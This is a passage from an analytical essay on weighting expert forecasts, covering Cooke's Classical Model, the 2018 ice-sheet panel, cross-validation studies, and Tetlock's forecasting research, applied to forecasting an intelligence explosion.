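Before adopting the method, the authorities in Brussels asked for a test in which two teams followed the same procedure separately, each with experts it had recruited itself. Few organisers can afford such a test. According to Bamber and colleagues, whose ice-sheet study is described below, the two groups' results agreed closely. This suggests that the answer did not depend much on who chose the experts. Both groups could still have shared the same mistaken beliefs, so their agreement does not show that the answer was right.

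The method supported decisions on the Caribbean island of Montserrat during an eruption that lasted from 1995 to 2018. Over 14 years, scientists held more than seventy rounds of expert judgement on the risks from the volcano. They asked about the same quantities each time, though conditions and some of the experts changed. Bamber and colleagues report that the results were consistent from round to round. A government that wanted to follow expert opinion on AI could repeat a panel in the same way, but unlike volcanologists, who have seen many other eruptions, its experts would be judging an intelligence explosion without having seen one before.

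### The ice-sheet panel of 2018

The closest parallel to an intelligence explosion is probably the future of the ice sheets in Greenland and Antarctica. The forecasts run for centuries, the process could speed itself up, and nobody has watched an ice sheet collapse. Satellites have measured the ice sheets for only about 25 years, and computer models leave out or simplify some processes that could matter a lot. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) used the Classical Model to estimate how much the ice might raise the sea.

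The organisers held two workshops of two days each, one in Washington with 13 experts and one near London with nine. The experts discussed the target questions as a group and then answered alone. For each of three ice sheets (Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica), they estimated how snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea would change sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. They did this for 2°C and 5°C of warming. On the second day, the organisers showed them preliminary results and let them revise their answers, but few did.

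The 16 seed questions came from glaciology, and the organisers published them in a separate data file. The experts' briefing note includes an example question from an earlier panel about how much mass, in kilograms per square metre, Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps gained or lost on average in 2009/2010. An expert might not know the figure but should be able to give a sensible range. Cooke and colleagues recall that the organisers spent more time agreeing on the best set of seed questions than coming up with candidates.

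The organisers discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the target questions, which left 20 experts. The table shows how seven of them scored on the seed questions.

| Expert | Calibration | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| 14 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 1.28 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.026 | 1.68 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.0039 | 1.96 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0000073 | 2.44 | 0 |
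| 2 | 0.000000014 | 1.99 | 0 |

Expert 1 was the most informative of the 20 but received no weight. Expert 3, who was the least informative but the best calibrated, received more than a quarter of the total. Twelve of the 20 experts, all of them active researchers in the field, fell below the cut-off of 0.01.

Bamber and colleagues chose this cut-off partly so that both workshops would be represented. It kept six experts from Washington and two from London. A cut-off of 0.399 scored best on the seed questions and would have kept only experts 3 and 14, both from Washington. The method uses exact formulas, but the organiser still has to decide how much a broad panel matters.

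Performance weighting lowered the forecast considerably. The table gives the rise in sea level from melting ice by 2100, in centimetres, if the world warms by 5°C. The first two rows assume that the processes are independent, while the last two use the experts' judgements of how they are related.

| Combination | Mean | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 experts, equal weights | 86 | 81 | 12 to 177 |
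| Performance weights, optimised cut-off | 56 | 51 | 1 to 130 |
| The eight retained experts, equal weights | 63 | 46 | −1 to 179 |
| The eight retained experts, performance weights | 59 | 43 | −1 to 170 |

The means can be compared across all rows, because the mean of a sum does not depend on how its parts are related, but the medians and ranges can be compared only within each pair of rows. Dropping twelve experts lowered the mean from 86 to 63 cm, and weighting the other eight by performance lowered it another 4 cm. Most of the reduction therefore came from choosing which experts to include, which is also the part of the method that works best in the invented panel.

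An earlier ice-sheet panel had shown a similar effect. Performance weighting gave all the weight to two of its nine experts and cut the median forecast for 2100, with 3°C of warming, from 58 to 31 cm. In both panels, the experts who did badly on the seed questions tended to expect more melting. That doesn't show that they were wrong about the melting, because nobody can check the forecasts for 2100 yet. The combined forecast of the 2018 panel's eight retained experts was better calibrated and more informative on the seed questions than that of all 20 with equal weights, but those same questions had set the weights.

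The published forecast for 5°C of warming adds about 8 cm for the ice loss already under way between 2000 and 2010, giving a median of 51 cm and a 90% range of 7 to 178 cm. By 2300, the range runs from 14 cm to almost 10 metres, so performance weighting did not produce a narrow answer where the experts were deeply uncertain.

It did not produce agreement either. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, reanalysed the answers and compared the two experts with the most weight. On average, expert 3 expected a rise of 79 cm by 2100 and expert 14 a rise of 43 cm. Two people can be equally good at judging their uncertainty about last year's glaciers and still have very different theories of what the ice will do.

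The weights were also somewhat fragile, although removing any one expert or seed question hardly changed the combined forecast. Cooke and colleagues set the weights using only 13 of the 16 seed questions, and repeated this for all 560 possible selections. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them received no weight in some selections and all of it in others. An organiser who lets one or two people dominate a panel should therefore expect those people to change if the questions change slightly.

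Other choices also affected the forecast. The experts had judged how likely extreme melting and extreme ice flow were to occur together. Including these judgements in the reanalysis raised the estimated chance of more than 2 metres of sea-level rise from the ice by 2100 from 1% to nearly 5%. For anyone planning sea walls, that difference could matter more than the weights. The seed questions had not tested the experts on judgements of this kind, and the studies that Hanea and Nane cite suggest that people who are good at giving ranges may be worse at making them.

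Vague definitions caused trouble even among specialists when Bamber and colleagues asked 22 experts about ice flowing into the sea. Four estimated the total flow, while the rest estimated only the part that raises sea level, which is smaller because ice already resting below sea level partly displaces water. One of the four had a large weight, so Bamber and colleagues had to correct that expert's answers with a computer model. Experts on AI disagree far more widely about what counts as recursive self-improvement, and no model could convert their answers from one definition to another afterwards.

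Glaciologists also have advantages that AI forecasters lack, because they know the physics of ice and can study how the ice sheets behaved in earlier warm periods. But their seed questions concerned gradually changing ice, while the highest forecasts depend on sudden instabilities, such as the collapse of tall ice cliffs after the floating ice in front of them has gone. An expert who is very well calibrated about Iceland's glaciers may therefore have no special insight into whether those cliffs will collapse.

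## Performance weights against equal weights in 49 expert panels

The Classical Model takes far more work than a simple average, so it is worth using only if it forecasts better. The ice-sheet panel could not show whether it does, because a fair comparison needs questions that were not used to set the weights.

### The case for equal weights

An organiser who uses equal weights needs no seed questions and never has to tell an expert that their forecast was given no weight. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, Burgman and colleagues) adds that all the experts can feel they have contributed equally. Equal weighting works for probabilities, ranges and single best guesses, and doesn't need a large panel. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) notes that groups of 5 to 12 people typically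 capture most of the benefit of averaging.

Equal weights are also robust, because an organiser who tries to find better weights may easily end up with worse ones. Suppose two experts make independent errors that average zero, with average squared errors of 1 and 2. Equal weights give the combined forecast an average squared error of 0.75. The best possible weights, with two thirds on the better expert, reduce it to 0.67. But if the organiser overestimates the difference and puts 90% on the better expert, it rises to 0.83. Any weight above 83% on that expert does worse than equal weights, and an organiser with only ten seed questions can easily make a mistake of that size.

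Formulas that estimate the best weights from past errors frequently lose to the simple average, a pattern economists call the forecast combination puzzle. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) reports that simple averages generally beat weights based only on past accuracy in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running US survey of economists. This may be because the panel's members kept changing. Weights based on past accuracy did relatively better in a retail sales competition. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) uses equal weights as its benchmark for inflation surveys because they are hard to beat. No forecaster in its sample took part in every quarter. Repeated surveys of AI experts would probably have the same turnover problem.

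In the United States, studies of earthquake risk at nuclear plants helped make equal weights a default. Large studies in the 1980s had produced different estimates of the hazard, and the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) reviewed them. In its 1997 report for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the committee concluded that the differences came from procedure rather than technical disagreement, so it concentrated on how experts should work together and on the role of the people who integrate their views. If all the experts have examined the same evidence and challenged one another's models, there is less reason to weight them differently. A later study of Swiss nuclear sites, PEGASOS, weighted its experts equally. The NRC still maintains the process, with guidance in *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* by Ake, Munson and colleagues. But the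 committee's finding about procedure does not show that equal weights produce more accurate forecasts, and damaging earthquakes are too rare for anyone to check this quickly.

The main drawback of equal weights is that the combined range can be very wide when experts disagree. Such a range may accurately reflect the disagreement but be of little use to someone who has to decide what to do next year.

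### Clemen's objection

Performance weights nearly always beat equal weights when researchers score both on the same questions they used to set the performance weights. They did so in 32 of the 33 panels that Colson and Cooke (2017) examined in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. This is expected because the method picks out the experts who did well on those questions, some of whom will have been lucky.

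In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), the decision scientist Robert Clemen therefore asked how the method performs on new questions. He also questioned whether its weights give experts a reason to be honest about each individual question. To test performance on new questions, he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 panels. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to performance weights would occur about 21% of the time. Clemen compared equal weights to an index fund that expert stock pickers never seem able to beat.

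In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) replied that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight, and the organiser then uses the higher weight to predict the answer to that question.

Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, illustrates this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and each is weighted in proportion to the probability they assigned to the observed tosses. After five heads and five tails, the weights are equal and the combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is removed, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a 32% chance. A missing head also gets 32%. When each of the ten tosses is forecast from the other nine, the weighted forecasts assign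 the results about one hundredth of the probability that a constant 50% forecast would. On new tosses, however, both methods would forecast 50%.

The Classical Model uses a different formula, but its weights can shift just as sharply. In a panel on how radioactive material spreads through the air, removing one question at a time moved one expert's weight between 40% and 100%.

To avoid this problem, Cooke split the seed questions of 13 panels into halves, set the weights on one half and tested them on the other, then did the reverse. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke calculated that this would happen by chance about once in 800 tries, but the calculation treats the two comparisons from each panel as independent, even though they involve the same experts. Performance weights did better in both comparisons for nine panels, equal weights did better in both for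 two, and the remaining two panels were split. Leaving out the split panels, a result this favourable to performance weights would occur by chance about 3% of the time, which is still evidence for them but considerably weaker.

Other researchers removed one question at a time and got mixed results. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 panels. When they extended the comparison to 40 panels in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009), the difference was no longer significant. Colson and Cooke object that many of the scores in these papers differ from those in the original studies, and that Lin and Cheng did not report checking their code against the standard software.

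### Testing the weights on questions held back

Colson and Cooke used cross-validation, which divides the seed questions into a training set and a test set. For a panel with ten seed questions, they used eight to set the weights. They then combined the experts' answers to the other two, once with those weights and once with equal weights, and scored both combinations. There are 45 ways to choose which two questions to hold back, so they repeated the process 45 times and averaged the scores. Each score is the product of calibration and informativeness, as for individual experts.

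The 33 panels came from studies that governments and other organisations had commissioned since 2006. Each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. When the training sets contained 80% of the questions, performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 panels, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries. The result was less clear with smaller training sets.

| Share of seed questions used to set the weights | Panels in which performance weights won | Average score ratio |
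|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 of 33 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 20 of 33 | 1.26 |
| 60% | 24 of 33 | 1.31 |
| 80% | 26 of 33 | 1.44 |

A ratio above 1 favours performance weights. The averages are geometric means, so a panel with a ratio of 2 and one with a ratio of one half cancel out. When all the seed questions were used both to set the weights and to test them, the average ratio was 3.36. Clemen was therefore right that much of the advantage would disappear on new questions, but some of it remained.

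The choice of an 80% split matters, because the results at 20% and 40% are not statistically significant. In 2013 Cooke recommended putting fewer than half of the questions in the training set and keeping at least eight for the test. Colson and Cooke changed this because weights based on a few questions are erratic and differ greatly from those a real study would use. That is a good reason, but each test then usually relies on only two or three questions. An 80% split also still has some of the bias that Cooke found in Clemen's method, which would make performance weights look worse than they are.

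Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 panels, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 42 panels, and the average score ratio rose to 1.63. If the earlier results did not change, performance weights won in all 16 added panels. The probability of 42 or more wins by chance is about one in five million. This is strong evidence that performance weights usually score better on new questions from the same set, by the Classical Model's own measure.

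### Narrower ranges at the cost of calibration

Performance weights had higher combined scores than equal weights because their forecasts were more informative, even though their average calibration score was lower (0.43 against 0.54). In the 33-panel analysis, performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as equal-weighted ones when at least half of the questions were in the training set. According to Cooke and colleagues, doubling informativeness roughly halves the width of a 90% range. A forecast with four fifths of the calibration score and twice the informativeness has a combined score about 1.6 times as high, close to the ratio they found.

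Cooke and colleagues seem too generous in concluding that the method makes forecasts much more informative "without sacrificing statistical accuracy". On a test of two or three questions, the Classical Model's formula gives a perfectly calibrated forecaster an average score of about 0.55, almost exactly what equal weights achieved. A forecaster whose 90% ranges contain only 75% of the true values, with the misses divided evenly between high and low, would average between 0.41 and 0.44. The performance-weighted forecasts therefore scored about as one would expect from a noticeably overconfident forecaster, at 0.43, though the comparison is rough because they may have had faults other than narrow ranges.

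A narrower range that misses more often can still be the better forecast. An engineer sizing a component may prefer it, while a government preparing for an intelligence explosion might care more about not ruling out an early date. Multiplying the two scores treats halving either one as equally bad, which not every user of the forecast would accept.

The gain was also larger when the panel included a very well-calibrated expert. The average ratio was 2.1 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 when it was lower. In the 33-panel analysis, the gain had no clear relationship with the number of experts or seed questions. Recruiting more experts therefore does not guarantee a gain unless one of them is unusually good at judging uncertainty.

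Performance weighting sometimes fails badly. In a panel called San Diego, with eight experts and ten seed questions, performance weights scored 0.61 on the full set of questions and equal weights scored 0.36. But on questions held back, performance weights scored less than half as much as equal weights. Without cross-validation, the organiser would have seen only a reason to trust the performance weights. Colson and Cooke suggest running cross-validation in each study and considering equal weights when performance weights fail. For a survey about AI, this check would take almost no extra work once the experts had answered the seed questions.

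### Most of the gain in point forecasts came from averaging distributions

People who ask experts for a single best guess usually average the answers. Cooke and colleagues compared this with asking experts for ranges, combining their probability distributions, and then taking the median of the combined distribution.

In one panel, 48 experts on foodborne disease estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The correct answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the combined distributions had medians close to 200 with both equal and performance weights. The median of a combined distribution is much less sensitive to a few very high guesses than the average of the medians is.

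Across 570 predictions, the error from averaging the experts' medians was typically 1.65 times the error from performance weighting. Performance weighting therefore reduced the error by about 39%, although the paper reports a 65% reduction. Combining the experts' distributions with equal weights reduced it by about 32%, and performance weights cut the remaining error by only about 11%. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining their distributions, which an organiser can do without seed questions.

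Even the 11% may be too high, because Cooke and colleagues do not describe holding back any questions for this comparison. In an experiment at Delft in the 1990s, the medians from equal and performance weights did not differ significantly in how close they came to the truth. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues held questions back in an analysis of 62 mostly older panels. The median from performance weights was closer to the truth than the median from equal weights in 74% of about 75 million predictions. These predictions came from repeatedly dividing the same seed questions, so they provide far less evidence than 75 million independent predictions would.

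### Are some experts really better than others?

If differences in performance were only luck, weighting experts by their scores would be pointless. Cooke and colleagues tested for this by shuffling answers among the experts in each panel. For example, with a panel of 15 experts who answered ten questions, a computer shuffles the 15 answers to each question and deals one to each of 15 imaginary experts, so each imaginary expert has a mixture of different people's answers. The computer then scores the imaginary experts and repeats the process 1,000 times.

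Scrambling answers among the experts doesn't change an equally weighted forecast, because the answers to each question stay the same, but it breaks up the record of anyone who is consistently good or bad. Suppose a panel has one excellent expert and fourteen who are badly overconfident. After scrambling, almost everyone has a poor record and nobody has an excellent one, so the panel's average calibration score falls. If the experts did not differ in skill, the real panel would look like any of the scrambled ones.

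Of the 49 real panels, 20 had an average calibration score above the 95th percentile of their scrambled versions, compared with the two or three expected by chance. The worst experts' scores were even harder to explain by luck than the best experts' scores, which fits the method's greater ability to detect serious overconfidence than to rank good forecasters. Cooke and colleagues estimate that chance could account for the differences in about one panel in five.

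This is good evidence that the experts differed, although part of the difference could be temporary. An expert who was tired or confused by the format would have done badly on all the questions that day, and the scrambling test can't distinguish that from a lasting difference in skill.

Cooke and colleagues also argue that rejecting chance means rejecting the idea that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights, but this does not follow. In the example of the two experts with squared errors of 1 and 2, one expert is better, yet equal weights still beat badly estimated performance weights. The scrambling test shows that experts differ in skill, but only tests on new questions can show whether an organiser has identified those differences well enough for performance weights to beat equal weights.

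About three quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, much as in the older studies. In 7 of the 33 panels, even the best-calibrated expert scored below that. Performance weighting can do little for such a panel except show the organiser that its experts are poorly calibrated.

The number of seed questions limits how finely the method can distinguish between experts. Cooke simulated a perfectly calibrated expert and one whose 90% ranges contained only 60% of the true values. The overconfident expert got the higher calibration score 24% of the time with five questions and 14% with ten. Even 50 questions were not enough to reliably distinguish the perfectly calibrated expert from one whose ranges contained 80% of the true values.

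### Evidence from outside Delft

Roger Cooke invented the Classical Model and co-wrote both the 33-panel and the 49-panel analyses. Thomas Mazzuchi, who co-wrote the second, had also worked on Eggstaff's analysis, and Colson and Cooke adapted Eggstaff's code. People who developed or regularly use a method may choose comparisons that favor it, even when they are trying to be fair. But the data are public, so critics can run their own tests. When two critics argued in 2015 that unequal weights were unlikely to bring significant benefits, Cooke (2015) complained in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that they had not used these data.

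Hemming and colleagues provide a more independent comparison, though one of them, Anca Hanea, also co-wrote a guide to the Classical Model. They asked 58 experts, in eight groups, 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. The experts answered by email, discussed each other's answers, and then answered again. The table gives the median result for the eight groups.

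| Method | Calibration score | Informativeness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges | 0.10 | 1.51 | 0.14 |
| Averaging distributions, equal weights | 0.36 | 1.14 | 0.41 |
| Averaging distributions, optimised performance weights | 0.36 | about 1.6 | 0.50 or 0.60 |

The last row gives one score for weights based on an expert's average informativeness and another for weights that change with how informative the expert is on each question. As in Cooke's panels, performance weights improved informativeness rather than calibration. But whether distributions or the ends of ranges were averaged mattered more than the choice of weights.

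In some groups, optimised performance weights produced less accurate best guesses than the median individual's. Hemming and colleagues also tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, which favours performance weighting. They conclude that the method can help but is not guaranteed to, and that whether it justifies the extra time depends on the decision.

Hemming and colleagues struggled to write questions about future events on the reef whose outcomes they could learn within three to six months, even though it is one of the most closely monitored ecosystems in the world. Such questions are easier to write about AI, because new models and benchmark results appear every few weeks.

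Hanea and colleagues tested Cooke's weights on yes-or-no forecasts of world events by a group who had already forecast well. The weights improved the group's Brier score slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Selecting good forecasters in advance leaves less room for the weights to improve accuracy.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports a similar pattern with language models in place of human experts. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, and Cooke's weights had their clearest advantage when some were unreliable. A survey that invites only well-qualified AI researchers may still need the weights, since most of the specialists in Cooke's panels were badly calibrated.

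### When seed questions share the same surprise

The Classical Model treats seed questions as independent, which can distort the scores when the questions are related. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations with related questions in which the standard test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%.

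Calleo corrects for this by estimating how many independent questions the seed questions are equivalent to. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although conclusions about individual experts depended on how Calleo modelled the dependence between questions. Adding more questions helps less and less. If the results' departures from an expert's expectations have a correlation of at least 0.25 for every pair of questions, no number of questions can carry more information than about 15 independent ones.

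Suppose the invented AI panel's 20 seed questions provide only as much information as ten independent ones, because many depend on the same few model releases. The simplest correction halves the test statistic behind each calibration score. With the same answers, B's score rises from about one in 700,000 to 0.002, which is still below the cut-off of 0.01, so B remains excluded. A's score stays at 1, but C's rises from 0.27 to 0.58, which raises C's weight from 32% to 51% and puts C ahead of A.

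Calleo found that such corrections also matter in real panels. Across 45 published studies, treating the questions as if there were only half to four fifths as many moved more than 5% of the optimised weight in 29 to 44% of cases.

Cross-validation cannot show whether skill on the seed questions carries over to the target question, because the held-back questions are also seed questions. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of methods for clinical trials, notes that Cooke's method assumes performance on the two kinds of question is highly correlated.

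## Fame, track record and accuracy in geopolitical forecasting

Most of Cooke's panels tested their experts only once, so the panels cannot show whether someone who forecasts well one year will do so again the next. Psychologists who study political forecasting have followed the same people for years. The first large study grew out of the kind of expert disagreement that is familiar from AI. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going and what would come next (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

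### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, including academics, officials and journalists. He collected their forecasts for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*.

Each question had three possible outcomes. The expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. Jason Collins's notes on the book give the example of whether GDP growth will be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Extracts on the website Daily Speculations put the total at 82,361 forecasts, while Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about "Experts"* gives 28,000. Both are probably right, since each answer consisted of three probabilities.

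Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is how well they separated events that happened from those that did not. He compared them with several benchmarks. The simplest, which he pictured as a chimpanzee throwing darts, gives every outcome one chance in three. The chimpanzee is perfectly calibrated because exactly one of the three outcomes always happens, but it has no discrimination at all. The experts were worse calibrated than the chimpanzee but better at discrimination, and their overall score was slightly higher. Menand's description of them as "poorer forecasters than dart-throwing monkeys", in his 2005 New Yorker review *Everybody's an Expert*, is true only of their calibration.

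Tetlock found no area in which the experts clearly outperformed simple formulas, which predicted either that things would stay as they were or that they would keep changing at their recent rate. More sophisticated statistical models did better than these formulas. The experts did beat a group of undergraduates, so some knowledge helped, as it did in DellaVigna and Pope's study of economists.

The experts' main fault was overconfidence. Tetlock told Shrink Rap Radio that events they considered 90% likely happened closer to 70% of the time, and those they considered 70% likely happened about half the time.

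Credentials made almost no difference to forecasting accuracy. An article from Marquette Law School quotes Tetlock's list of things that did not matter, including doctorates, years of experience and access to classified information. The finding about classified information is some evidence against giving AI company insiders extra weight for what they know. But a company's internal measurements of its research speed are probably more informative about an intelligence explosion than most secret reports are about next year's election.

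The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Tackling Tetlock* (Bet On It) that the study made experts look worse than they are, because Tetlock chose hard questions on which informed people disagreed. Experts would have easily beaten the chimpanzee if he had also asked questions with obvious answers. This is a fair objection to using the study to dismiss expertise in general. It matters less here because informed people also disagree about an intelligence explosion.

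### Why famous experts did slightly worse

Prominent experts were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) called fame the "one consistent differentiator" between better and worse forecasters, and the Marquette article makes a similar claim. Both exaggerate, because Tetlock found that an expert's style of thinking mattered more than fame. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted their own foresight, whom he called "foxes", forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explained the world through one big idea.

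Thinking style may also account for part of the link with fame. Experts who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). If thinking style were the only connection between fame and overconfidence, their correlation would be 0.37 × 0.28, or about 0.10, and fame would explain about 1% of the variation in overconfidence. The full relationship may be stronger, since fame could affect forecasts in other ways, but these figures are not evidence of a large effect.

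One likely explanation is that the media select confident people. Television bookers and reporters prefer guests who make strong, coherent points to guests who list several considerations on each side. Tetlock described experts, the media and the public as a "symbiotic triangle", in which the public likes confident experts, the media supply them, and the experts profit from appearing. Fame could also make people overconfident, or discourage them from abandoning a view that made them famous. The correlations alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

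An organiser should therefore be wary of choosing AI experts from the news, where the same selection probably occurs. But the effect is too small to justify giving famous experts less weight, and the pooled result from Burgman's workshops is weak evidence of the opposite effect. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours, in *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, that "completely ignoring" experts would be dangerous.

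### The IARPA tournament

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament to find better ways to predict world events. Five university-based teams recruited forecasters and submitted daily probabilities on questions about elections, wars, treaties and markets. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers helped lead the Good Judgment Project, whose thousands of volunteers were mostly not professional analysts. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the project beat the tournament's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams.

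The project scored people with an older form of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes. On a yes-or-no question this doubles the score described earlier, so a forecast of 50% gets 0.5 instead of 0.25. The project scored each forecaster's latest forecast for every day a question was open, then averaged the daily scores. If someone says 60% for the first half of that time and 90% for the second half, and the event happens, their daily scores are 0.32 and then 0.02, which average 0.17. Someone who had said 90% from the start would have scored 0.02, so the method rewards people for being right early.

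*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project randomly assigned volunteers to conditions. Some were trained in probability and learned to look for comparable past cases and average several estimates. Some worked alone, while others worked in teams that shared information and debated their reasons. Training and teamwork each improved both calibration and discrimination. Because the assignment was random, differences between the people in each group are unlikely to explain these gains.

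The project's forecasters were also much less overconfident than Tetlock's earlier experts. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points on average, and training and teamwork together reduced the gap to 1 point. They had advantages the earlier experts lacked, including shorter-term questions and regular feedback on their scores.

### How long forecasting skill lasted

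After the first year, the project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, about 60 people, superforecasters and put them in elite teams, and it repeated the selection in later years. If their success had been mostly luck, their scores should have fallen back towards the average. In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues report no such fall in either of the next two years. The superforecasters stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions on many topics.

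Tetlock and Gardner put the correlation between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next at about 0.65, and report that around 70% of superforecasters remained in the top 2% the following year. This is strong evidence that accuracy on such questions is a lasting skill, evidence that a single session with a panel could not provide.

However, skill alone does not explain both figures. If scores followed a bell curve in both years with a correlation of 0.65, only about 27% of the top 2% would be expected to stay there. The project had also given the superforecasters capable teammates and a title to live up to, and they worked hard, all of which probably helped them stay on top. Mellers and colleagues therefore conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". If an organiser only sends last year's best forecasters another questionnaire, more of them will probably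 drop out of the top group.

Another paper by Mellers and colleagues, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), looked for traits that predicted accuracy, using more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. The best forecasters did better on reasoning tests, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. They also spent longer on questions and updated their forecasts more often. Part of the advantage from updating comes from the daily scoring, which rewards people who return to a question with newer information. But frequent updating also shows how closely someone is following events, which a survey that asks AI experts for their views only once can't measure.

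### From many forecasts to one

Before combining its forecasts, the Good Judgment Project discounted old ones, because somebody who last looked at a question two months ago may have missed important news. It then gave more weight to people with better past accuracy and to those who updated more often. After combining the forecasts, it made the result more extreme.

Suppose three forecasters, D, E and F, recently estimated the probability that two countries will sign a ceasefire by June. The organiser scores each forecaster on past accuracy and on updating, multiplies the two scores, and divides each product by the sum of the three products.

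| Forecaster | Forecast | Past accuracy | Updating | Weight | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 80% | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.39 |
| E | 70% | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| F | 30% | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.85 |

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). They are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Moving from 98% to 99% halves the chance of being wrong, so it makes sense that this step is much larger on the log-odds scale than the step from 50% to 51%. The weighted average of the three log-odds is 0.6 × 1.39 + 0.3 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 0.85, or about 1.00, which corresponds to a probability of 73%.

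The last step, extremising, multiplies the average log-odds by a number a greater than 1, which pushes the forecast away from 50%. With a = 2, the log-odds become 2.00 and the combined forecast rises to 88%.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) derived this step in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*. In their model, each person's log-odds equal the correct log-odds divided by *a*, plus random error. Averaging many people's log-odds removes most of the random error but leaves a result too close to zero, and multiplying by *a* corrects this. An organiser estimates *a* from questions that have already resolved. The formula weights everyone equally. It outperformed several widely used ways of combining forecasts when applied to more than 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical events.

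Extremising a group's forecast, or making it more confident, can be justified even though individuals are usually overconfident, because each person knows only part of what the group knows. Suppose three advisers each start at 50% and move to 70% after reading a report. If they all read the same report, the group should say 70%. If they each read a different, independent report, each report multiplies the odds by 7/3, giving combined odds of about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. Moving the group's forecast from 70% to 93% requires raising its odds to the power a = 3. For this reason, Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that organisers should extremise more when the forecasters' viewpoints are more diverse.

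The table compares the possible forecasts of a ceasefire, using the simple form of the Brier score from earlier sections.

| Method | Combined forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the probabilities | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Average log-odds, equal weights | 61% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Average log-odds, performance weights | 73% | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Performance weights, then extremising | 88% | 0.01 | 0.78 |

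Averaging in log-odds makes little difference here. Weighting and extremising both make a large difference, but their effects can be hard to tell apart. Extremising the equally weighted forecast would have given 72%, almost the same as weighting alone. If a project uses both steps and forecasts well, its accuracy is therefore only indirect evidence for either step. Extremising is also risky, because a forecast of 88% that turns out wrong scores more than twice as badly as the plain average.

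### What weighting added

The gain from training is the easiest to isolate. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that forecasters who received less than an hour of training had Brier scores 6 to 11% better than untrained forecasters over four years. Tetlock and Gardner report that teams of ordinary forecasters beat the combined forecast of people working alone by about 10%. These percentages use different baselines, so they can't be added together.

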